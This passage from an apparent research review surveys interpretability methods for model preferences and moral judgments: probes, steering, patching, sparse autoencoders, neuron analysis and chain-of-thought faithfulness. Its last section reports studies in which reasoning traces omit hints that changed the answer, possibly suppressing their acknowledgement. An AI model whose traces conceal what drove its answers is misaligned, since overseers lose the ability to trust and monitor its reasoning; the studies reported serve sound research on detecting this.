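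A more precise experiment changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, so that one version ended with a fascination for TED talks on AI and another with finding them painfully dull. Across comparisons like this, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Gilg and colleagues also gave the models conflicting tastes, such as loving cheese but finding maths tedious, and then a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The two tastes therefore seem to be already combined in the hidden state that the probe reads, in roughly the way they are in the choice.

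The personas also bear on whether a model that imitates people has preferences of its own. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. This correlation is weak, but it would be negative if the probe tracked only what the assistant likes. The probe's direction seems to represent, at least in part, how favourable a task is to whichever character the model is playing. This shared representation may not extend to characters that developers train into the weights. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the old probe had a correlation of only −0.10 with the new utilities.

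### Steering the choice

To steer, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model is running. Gilg and colleagues did this on the words of the two tasks in a choice prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the preference vector scaled to length 1, $\lVert h \rVert$ is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. They used $+c$ on one task and $-c$ on the other, and observed which task Gemma chose.

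At layer 23, as $c$ went from −0.06 to +0.06, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99 across 150 pairs of tasks, each tested in both orders. A change of 6% of the typical length of a hidden state thus almost completely determined the model's choices. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the result doesn't come from disrupting the network in general.

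Steering only one of the tasks produced about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, strong downward steering on a task made the model avoid it every time, while upward steering made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already valued most of these tasks highly. They chose which range of steering strengths to display after seeing the results, but that can hardly explain an effect this large.

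When the researchers steered towards a harmless task, the evil persona chose it, even though its instructions favour harm. We would not expect this if the direction represented willingness to obey the persona's instructions. Across six personas, the same vector moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average.

### Why the best layers differ

Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers. Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, with the strongest effect at layer 23, and hardly worked after layer 35. The probe could already predict utilities with a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2. It did best around layer 32 and still worked well at layer 59.

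The difference arises partly because the two methods act on different tokens. Gilg and colleagues steered on the words of the tasks, but they read the probe at the end of the prompt. Attention has to carry information about the tasks from their words to the end of the prompt before it can affect the reply. A change to those words at layer 23 comes early enough for this, while a change at layer 40 comes too late. (Copying the hidden state at the end of the prompt from one run into another changed the choice mostly at layers 28 to 34, which fits this order of events.)

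The information stays readable afterwards because later layers only add to the hidden state. A researcher who picks the layer where a probe works best may therefore be reading the result of a computation that has already finished, and steering at that layer may be too late to change it.

### Directions that predict but don't steer

A good probe doesn't guarantee successful steering, even at the best layer. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe reached a correlation of 0.946, higher than the 0.874 at Gemma's steering layer. But steering along the probe's direction changed the choice probability by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Increasing the steering strength up to twice the length of the hidden state didn't help much. The Qwen experiment was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks and six layers. Qwen also has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward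 networks and may respond differently to steering at a single layer. The failure could mean that this direction doesn't drive Qwen's choices or that the method doesn't suit Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a geometric reason why a good direction for reading can be a poor one for steering. Suppose that two of the numbers in a hidden state are each 1 higher, on average, for tasks the model likes than for tasks it dislikes. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1, while the second has a variance of 9 because it also responds to other things. The best linear probe divides each average difference by the variance:

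$$w \propto \left(\tfrac{1}{1},\ \tfrac{1}{9}\right)$$

The probe direction $w$ puts nine times as much weight on the first number as on the second because the second is noisy. If later layers rely on the second number, steering along $w$ will have little effect, and the plain difference between the averages, (1, 1), would be a better direction to steer along.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, limiting how much the steering altered predictions on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for probing was. But the difference between averages doesn't steer reliably for every concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicting instructions, such as whether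 to answer in plain text or in a data format. The difference between averages separated the cases best but steered poorly, scoring 0.156 against 0.530 for an average of four probes.

Probes can also succeed at points in training where steering fails. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different points in training. At each of eight points, Xun trained probes on four kinds of narrow question-answering task and then steered the models along the probes' directions. The probes were almost perfect by step 1,000 of 143,000 at every size. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, steering had no more effect than random directions might. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. The only significant improvement came in the largest model at step 8,000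 and had disappeared by step 16,000.

According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable "before they become causal". The results support only the claim that they become readable, because steering never became reliably effective. With 48 tests, one or two would look significant by chance, so the isolated success is weak evidence, as Xun accepts. At the standard steering strength, no effect was larger than 0.016 logits, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 50.4%. Xun reports that stronger steering did no better.

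It is less clear what the probes had found at step 1,000. At the start, the largest model's outputs separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance, so the information was in the hidden states long before the model could use it to answer. But a variable that a probe can read this early may also be easy to read from the wording of the question. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models had weaker results in the same direction. The study used simple tasks with right answers, not preferences, so it doesn't show that preference vectors develop in the same way.

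### Pain and pleasure

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied a choice where wording is an especially serious problem. They told Gemma-2-9B to maximize its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure, with the intensity of each varied across prompts. They then probed the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

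From the first two layers onward, the probes scored every pleasure prompt higher than every pain prompt, giving an AUC of 1.00. A baseline that only counted words and word pairs had an AUC of 0.741, where 0.5 is chance. This score probably understates how much the wording contributed. One set of prompts contained the word "pain" and the other contained "pleasure", so checking for those two words would separate the sets perfectly.

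Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts, so the perfect result doesn't show how well the probes would work on new ones. Gilg and colleagues' probes, by contrast, had to predict utilities for tasks, and even topics, that were not in their training data. Bianco and Shiller cautiously treat their result as evidence that the information is accessible. In the first two layers, the model has had little chance to do more than pass on which words came earlier.

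The steering results are more informative about whether the model uses these representations. Bianco and Shiller took the difference between the average activations for pleasure and pain, added multiples of it at the last token, and measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3". Without steering, this gap was 1.25, which gives "2" a probability of 78% if we ignore all other tokens. Steering had the largest effect on the attention output at layer 14. There, the strongest steering in each direction changed the gap by +2.00 and −2.19, which brings the probability of "2" to about 96% and 28%.

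Small pushes did almost nothing, and steering the hidden state at layer 13 had the reverse effect. Removing the direction from the hidden state at layer 15 reduced the gap by only 0.125. The distinction between pain and pleasure is thus perfectly readable long before the layers where steering worked best, and even at those layers it affects the model only modestly.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closer to testing whether a model can attach a value to an option and act on it later. They built a direction from passages describing good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. A model first wrote short passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without steering. The researchers then had it process the same text again and steered it only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off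 and asked the model to choose a zone.

The words were identical in every condition, so only the stored activations from earlier in the conversation could affect the choice. Models were more likely to choose a zone after positive steering and less likely after negative steering, in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of seven models, but not in Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-32B. The effect was about as strong when the passages described somebody else's visit, which suggests that the models treat the value as a property of the zone. In the one model family the researchers followed through training, the effect was nearly absent at first and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on preferences between answers.

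Berg and Kaiser's experiment shows that a hidden value attached to an option can affect a later choice. But they attached the value themselves, so the experiment can't show that models attach such values on their own when they read about a kayak or a maths problem.

### What successful steering leaves open

One of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief is use, meaning that a representation should help to produce the model's output. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested this condition for beliefs by steering models along probe directions, which reliably changed what the models did. By the same reasoning, Gemma's preference vector would count as a representation that the model uses. But steering shows only that a direction *can* change the model's choices, and the direction may have little effect on them without steering.

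Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers for each task, $q$ and $p$, and that $p$ is always a tenth of $q$. The model chooses the task with the larger value of $3q + p$. An attractive task has $q = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, while a dull one has $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.02$.

| Intervention | Attractive task | Dull task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | Attractive |
| Add 4 to the dull task's $p$ | 3.1 | 4.62 | Dull |
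| Set $p$ to 0 for both | 3.0 | 0.6 | Attractive |

A probe that read only $p$ would rank the tasks perfectly, and steering along $p$ would reverse the choice. Yet $p$ contributes only about 3% of each score, and the model would choose the same way without it. To check for this, one could compare the size of the steering push with how much the tasks naturally differ along the same direction. If a push no larger than the natural difference reverses a choice, the direction is more likely to affect choices in ordinary use.

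Gilg and colleagues removed their direction from Gemma's hidden states. The model still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when the direction was removed at layer 23, where steering worked best. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. So the model doesn't need this direction to choose as it does. Gilg and colleagues claim that a direction exists that predicts and steers choices, not that it is the only one.

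The removal doesn't show that the vector is unused either. Removing a single direction "is not a necessity test", in the words of the full title of *Refit the Probe*, because the same information may remain elsewhere. After Gilg and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma, a new probe trained on what was left predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, though much worse on unfamiliar ones. The model might normally use the preference vector and rely on other directions only when it is missing.

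It is also somewhat unclear what the vector represents. Without further training, the same probe scored true statements higher than false ones, with a difference in averages of about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe generalizes to another kind of preference, since the assistant prefers saying true things. But the vector could also represent a broader kind of approval that covers both correct statements and appealing tasks.

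Even if Gemma chooses by this value, steering doesn't show how the network computed it. The value is unlikely to be a fixed score for pleasant wording, because the same task received different scores under different personas. But the model might work out what completing a task would involve, recall how assistants usually respond to such requests, or predict what the current character would say. Each could produce the same value at the end of the prompt, and steering it would have the same effect on the choice.

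## Tracing the computation: patching and circuits

Researchers study how a network makes a choice by intervening on individual components, such as attention heads, and measuring how much each one contributes to the answer. They hope to identify a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out part of the computation.

### Copying the output of one attention head

Activation patching starts with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in only a word or two. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses pairs such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". Each prompt's score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". Suppose comforting scores 0.5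 and mocking scores −0.3, a gap of 0.8.

The researchers then run the model on "mocking" again, but replace the output of one attention head with what the same head produced on "comforting". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each copied vector has a matching position. If the score rises from −0.3 to −0.1, the head has an effect of 0.2 and closes a quarter of the gap. After repeating this for every head, Liga and colleagues divide the size of each effect $e_h$ by the total for all heads:

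$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_k |e_k|}$$

If a network had only four heads, with effects of 0.2, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.05, the absolute values would add up to 0.4 and the first head's share would be one half, even though it closes only a quarter of the gap. The researchers measure each effect with all the other heads unchanged, so the effects don't have to add up to the gap.

They use shares because raw effects were misleading. They first compared moral pairs with neutral ones, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter, and 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. But the average effect was almost the same on pairs about prudence, manners and other non-moral standards that used the same sentence frame and answer words as the moral pairs. The original difference therefore came from something about the neutral prompts other than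 their lack of moral content, and didn't show that most of the network specializes in morality. Dividing each head's effect by the total removes differences that nearly all heads have in common.

### Removing components

Patching shows that a head's output can shift an answer. To find out whether the model relies on the head, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove its contribution. Liga and colleagues do this by replacing the head's output with its average. If the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the model has lost a quarter of its preference.

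If the gap stays the same, another head may have taken over the removed head's function, so the result is as ambiguous as that of removing Gemma's preference vector. Ablation can also overstate a component's role in evaluation, since a model may answer badly after losing a head that only helps it parse the sentence. Researchers therefore remove randomly chosen heads as well and repeat the ablation on tasks that require no evaluation.

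### What comparing two values would require

A claim such as "the model compares $u(A)$ with $u(B)$ and chooses the larger" describes a whole procedure, so finding some important heads doesn't establish it. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for such claims. A researcher writes the procedure as a small program and matches each variable to part of the network's hidden state. The program describes the network if changing a variable in the program always leads to the same answer as changing the matching part of the network.

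Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the wrongness of situations 1 and 2, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the matching parts of the hidden state. The researcher runs the model on a prompt $b$ but copies in $h_1$ from another prompt $d$. The standard requires that

$$\text{Network}(b;\ h_1 \leftarrow h_1(d)) = \text{Program}(b;\ u_1 \leftarrow u_1(d))$$

for every $b$ and $d$ in the range that the claim covers. The same has to hold for $h_2$, and for changes to both at once. If the unfair grade has a wrongness of 3, the graffiti 2 and the ambassador's joke 1, the program makes these predictions:

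| Situations 1 and 2 | Value copied into situation 1 | Comparison | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade, graffiti | None | 3 against 2 | "1" |
| Grade, graffiti | The joke's | 1 against 2 | Changes to "2" |
| Grade, joke | The graffiti's | 2 against 1 | Stays "1" |
| Joke, graffiti | The grade's | 3 against 2 | Changes from "2" to "1" |

The third row is there to catch a patch that merely disrupts the model or always pushes it towards "2".

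These swaps don't rule out a model that looks up every pair in a stored table. If the researcher copies everything the model represents about the joke, this model will look up the joke and the graffiti and also answer "2". So $h_1$ has to carry only how wrong the situation is. After the swap in the second row, the model should treat the unfair grade as if it were as mild as the joke, but still be able to say that it involves a professor. The program also uses one scale for both situations, so a value taken from situation 1 should also work when it replaces the value for situation 2.

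Gilg and colleagues' steering meets part of this standard, because raising the value of either task made Gemma choose it. But they chose how much to raise the value, whereas the standard requires copying in the value of a particular third task and correctly predicting the resulting choice. In practice, no large network matches a simple program every time, so researchers report how often or how closely the two agree.

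### Moral judgment and other kinds of judgment

An attention head that shifts the answer about mocking a child could be responding to the moral content of the sentence, to the word "morally", or to any judgment of conduct by some standard, moral or not. Liga and colleagues designed their main experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

They wrote new pairs and had five annotators rate them without knowing which kind each pair was meant to be. They kept 227 pairs. Of these, 80 are moral and 107 are about other standards, namely prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. In one of the 107, someone either inspects or forgets the tent before a first camping trip, and in another, someone either greets or avoids the host at a party. The other 40 pairs describe things, such as a harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators'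 moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other standards.

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They had already used a separate set of pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that looked most specific to morality. They then measured the combined share of these heads on the new pairs, with and without "morally" at the end of the prompt.

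| What the heads respond to | Expected share on the new pairs |
|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger for moral pairs than for other standards, with or without the word |
| Judgment by any standard | Equal for both, with or without the word |
| The word "morally" | No larger than for random heads when the word is absent |

The ratio of the heads' share on moral pairs to their share on other standards was 1.00 with the word (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Without the word, their share was also four to five times that of ten random heads. So the heads contribute about equally to judging moral faults, such as a cruel remark, and other faults, such as a badly packed tent.

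"Judgment by any standard" is also too narrow a description of what the heads do. They accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about other standards than on the descriptions of things. Liga and colleagues then tried 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners. They seem to help evaluate good and bad in general, and somewhat more when a person is involved.

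Removing the ten heads weakened the preference for the better version in every kind of prompt that the researchers tried. The table shows the median loss across the 14 models. (The scores differ slightly between prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.)

| Prompt | Loss on moral pairs | Loss on pairs about other standards |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then "... is morally" | 23% | 28% |
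| Two example sentences, then "... is" | 18% | 21% |
| "... is" alone | 24% | 22% |
| A question whether it is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| "... is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% |

The researchers also used 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios labelled acceptable or unacceptable. In one, a person trains an enormous dog to shake hands, and in another, a person smothers a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. The result therefore isn't limited to sentences the researchers wrote themselves.

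Most consistency tests use options A and B, so that row matters most for them, but it has the weakest evidence for a general evaluation circuit. Removing the ten heads weakened the preference more than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs and seven on the other pairs. In two models, removing them made the preference stronger. The circuit is well supported for sentences that end in a word such as "good" or "wrong", but only some models seem to need it when they output an option's label.

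### Features that respond to a word

Researchers also look for moral components with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set. Liga and colleagues used 14 such sets, from seven of the models, and picked the features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones.

Most of these features responded mainly to the word "morally". In one set, their average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced "morally" with "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they added "morally". Neutral prompts with the word, such as one about a harvest, therefore activated the supposed moral features far more than moral prompts without it. Across the 14 sets, the features were 70% to 99% as active on descriptions as on moral phrases when both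 ended in "morally".

Labelling a component by what activates it leaves its causal role untested. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used automatically generated descriptions to find ethics-related neurons in 54 moral prompts. About 5% of the neurons their tool listed had such descriptions. The highest-ranked of these typically came third by activation in trolley problems, compared with ninth in most other prompts. The researchers didn't intervene on any neurons, and they point out that a high rank doesn't establish causal weight, nor does the small share mean that ethics plays a small role.

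The autoencoders reconstructed each prompt fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. The models may therefore represent moral content in a way that the autoencoders' features miss.

### What moral answers show about moral weighing

A model that ranks moral situations consistently could be using a general measure of how good or bad something is, which it also applies to things such as rude guests and lost raffles. Such a model would pass the tests that Wasson and colleagues used without weighing care against loyalty. To conclude that it weighs moral values, a researcher needs evidence that it represents which value is at stake and that this representation affects its answer.

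Liga and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. When they asked the models to complete "... is a matter of", the most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts, where guessing would match 20%. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, they also removed a direction associated with moral words from the hidden state. In seven of these, the preference on moral pairs fell by a few per cent, more than on other pairs. So information about the standard is easy to read from the models but has only a small measured effect on their verdicts. The study compared morality with other standards, such as prudence and manners, so it can't show whether a model treats care and loyalty differently.

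A simple classifier could also identify which standard was involved in 83% of cases from the outputs of the ten heads, but it did equally well with the outputs of ten random heads.

These results don't show that the models' moral judgments are fake. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people judge morality with a separate faculty or with a general capacity for evaluation, and nobody takes the second answer to mean that people have no moral values. The ten heads also account for only part of the preference. They could be collecting the results of separate moral and practical assessments made elsewhere, and Liga and colleagues say they can't tell exactly what each head computes.

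In one comparison, the answers did respond to a morally relevant difference. The researchers paired harm to others with harm to oneself, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. Across 23 such scenarios, the models judged the harm to others more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. The components the researchers had labelled moral explained little of this difference in judgment.

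### A preference for 17

Moral choices are hard to trace because so many things can affect them. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) studies a simpler case, in which a model has to give a number between 1 and 30 and any whole number in that range is correct. In one test, Qwen3-4B still put 79% of the probability it gave to the 30 candidates on 17.

Huang and Liu found a single neuron that could change the answer. In one prompt, increasing its activation just before the answer changed 17 to 15. The model outputs each digit separately, and it wrote "1" in both cases. Although the edit had ended and the text so far was identical, the model then wrote "5" instead of "7". It had stored information from the edited position, and attention heads retrieved that information for the second digit. Replacing the output of one such head restored 17.

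Replacing the outputs of the other heads in that layer also restored 17. The two replacements made about the same immediate contribution to the final scores, but their eventual effects on the log-odds of 7 against 5 differed by 0.119. When Huang and Liu held the later feed-forward networks fixed, the difference shrank to 0.0025. Later layers had responded differently to the two changes, so researchers can't judge a component's importance from its immediate contribution alone.

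The neuron affects more than one prompt. With a range of 1 to 40 and new wordings, setting its activation to zero raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%, while editing any of 100 random neurons had almost no effect. On one new prompt, however, the edit changed the probabilities but not the answer, and only one of 12 further wordings qualified for the detailed tracing. Huang and Liu explain part of how an imposed change travels through the network, but they don't claim to have found the circuit behind the model's ordinary preference for 17. It remains unknown how the preference arose in training and which components normally produce it.

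### Storing a belief and selecting it

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, came closer to matching a network with a procedure. Their prompts contain statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model has to answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what color the cup is.

They trained a small set of directions in the hidden state to hold the colour, so that copying the values along them from a prompt about a red cup into one about a blue cup changed the answer to red. They then tested the directions on new prompts. Directions trained only on questions about belief also worked on questions about reality, with 87% to 95% as much control over the answer. The model therefore seems to store the believed colour and the real colour in the same format, which does not mark which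 one Anna believes.

The choice between belief and reality happens at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues copied a different set of directions into that position from a prompt about someone's belief, which involved another object and another colour. The model switched every time from the cup's true colour to the colour Anna believed it to be. If the directions had carried a colour, the model should have given the one from the other prompt. Directions copied from a statement about reality had the opposite effect.

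They also removed these selecting directions while the model was running normally. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality directions reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore uses these directions in ordinary operation, and the removal results are stronger evidence of this than a patch that changes the answer.

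In one model, Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the token that names the colour, and it identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality. But the directions that controlled the answer at that token did not separate the two cases, so the probe alone would have given a different impression of how the model produced its answer.

The same design could test some of the process claims about preferences. In the belief-action tests, a researcher could alter a stored probability and check whether the model's statement and decision both change. If they do, one internal estimate probably drives both. For a model that plays different characters, a researcher could copy in only the information about who is choosing, then check whether the model picks the current option that character would prefer.

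### When several explanations fit

Even a successful test of this kind doesn't identify a unique procedure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines two ways of finding a procedure. A researcher can locate a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, or start with a candidate procedure and look for it in the network. With the first approach, different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit allowed different interpretations. With the second, several procedures passed the causal tests for the same network, and a single procedure could match different parts of it.

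With preferences, for example, one program might choose the outcome it rates as better, while another chooses the outcome a typical author would approve of. If the two ratings agree on every outcome tested, both programs predict the same result for every swap, so no intervention within that set can distinguish which one describes the model. The researcher would have to include outcomes that the first program rates highly but a typical author would not approve of.

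The search for a match can also be too flexible. Steele and colleagues caution that training can find a set of directions that passes such a test even if the model doesn't normally use it. They limited this risk by allowing only simple linear directions and by checking what happened when they removed the directions.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions two ways to respond when several explanations survive testing. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts and controls the behaviour well enough, or require an explanation to meet several different criteria. For many purposes, the surviving explanations may also share the features that matter. If all of them include a separate value for each option, the claim that the model compares stored values is safe, although where those values are stored and exactly what they represent are still open questions. The dispute over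 modular addition shows that researchers can disagree about whether two descriptions refer to different procedures.

### Errors in patching, and the models studied

The result of a patch depends on the prompts and the score the researchers use. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched models reading Python code whose comments or names contradicted what the code did. In early layers the important information was at the changed words, in middle layers at a few other tokens, and in late layers near the end of the prompt. They treat such results as evidence of a causal contribution in that set-up, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

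Patching every component separately also takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the score at the activation's starting value. If the score is $a^2$ and the activation $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true change.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that such errors come mostly from how later layers respond, so inspecting the component itself doesn't reveal them. Their correction also uses the curvature of the score, which in this example adds the missing 4. On Llama-3.1-8B, a multi-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. Liga and colleagues' main comparison avoids this problem because they actually patched each head.

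A bigger limitation is that these studies used much less capable models than recent consistency tests do. Liga and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion parameters, Steele and colleagues traced belief in models with 7 and 14 billion, and Huang and Liu studied one with 4 billion in detail. When Huang and Liu searched two larger models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, they found no single neuron that met their criterion. The prompts were also short, and the researchers measured the next few tokens without letting the model reason first. The models in recent consistency tests are often available only through an interface that gives no access to activations.

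Developers do have that access, but they may not use it to map complete circuits. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. It now prioritises nearer-term safety uses, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding its cause.

### Whether single neurons are readable

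Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network short of neurons packs several concepts into the same ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea, such as a neuron for the letters "iy" that came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

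Other studies support parts of this view. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the hidden state as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it added "John" in both cases.

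If this is right, researchers could study what contributes to a preference using the model's own neurons, without first training an autoencoder that may miss the important differences. They might see whether an option's value depends on neurons for harm, pleasant wording or what people usually say. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, though the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

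Even if individual neurons were readable, the whole computation might not be. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects neurons to be free of superposition but thinks the hidden state still uses it to compress concepts. Preference vectors are directions in the hidden state, so on this view they could mix a preference with other things even if every neuron had a single function.

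A good description of a neuron is also no substitute for intervening on it. The automatic description of the "John" neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention "John". Liga and colleagues found neurons in four Llama models that separated moral pairs from the others, and removing them lowered the moral preference by 5% to 9%. But in the seatbelt scenarios, removing the same neurons weakened judgments about your own seatbelt and your child's by about the same amount. The neurons were responding more to the kind of harm described than to whether it was a moral matter.

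## What reasoning traces and self-reports can show

Outside researchers can't patch the activations of most models in recent consistency tests, but many of these models write a reasoning trace that a tester can read. Suppose a model has to say whether the unfair grade or the courthouse graffiti is worse. It writes that the grade hurts a person while the graffiti only damages a building, that hurting people is worse, and that the answer is therefore "1". This looks like weighing, but the text could relate to the answer in three ways:

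- The trace may be a step that produces the answer. The model answers "1" because of what it wrote, and would have answered differently after a different text.
- It may be a partial record. The written reasons matter, but so does something they leave out, such as a leaning towards whichever situation comes first.
- It may be a justification. The model had settled on "1" before it wrote anything, and the text supplies reasons for that answer.

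A single trace can combine these. The trace is always part of the input when the model answers, so it could affect the answer, and researchers have to test whether it does.

### Planted hints

If researchers add a hint to the prompt and the answer changes, they know one cause of the answer and can check whether the trace mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The suggestions influenced the models' answers, but the traces didn't mention them.

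Later studies measure how often the reasoning trace acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, and the hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

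These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress the acknowledgement. But a short final answer leaves out most of what the reasoning contains, so the gap could arise without suppression.

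Even a high acknowledgment rate covers only the causes that researchers thought to plant. Models may also acknowledge some kinds of influence more readily than others. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

In a consistency test, the order of the options can serve as the hint. A tester can sample many traces with the grade and the graffiti in one order, then many with the order reversed. If the model's most frequent choice changes with the order but the traces mention only harm and property, they leave out a factor that affected the choice.

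### Removing or rewriting the trace

Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them, then checked whether the models' answers changed. The models relied on their traces much more in some tasks than in others.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for a model's answer in its hidden state before the reasoning trace began. It tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none trained specifically to reason, on four kinds of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe used the hidden state at that final colon to predict the answer the model would give after its reasoning. The probe predicted "yes" or "no" rather than the option letter, because the letters were randomly assigned to the two answers.

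| Task | Average accuracy without a trace | Average accuracy with a trace | AUC of the probe, range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 86% | 86% | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 72% | 82% | 0.808 to 0.961 |
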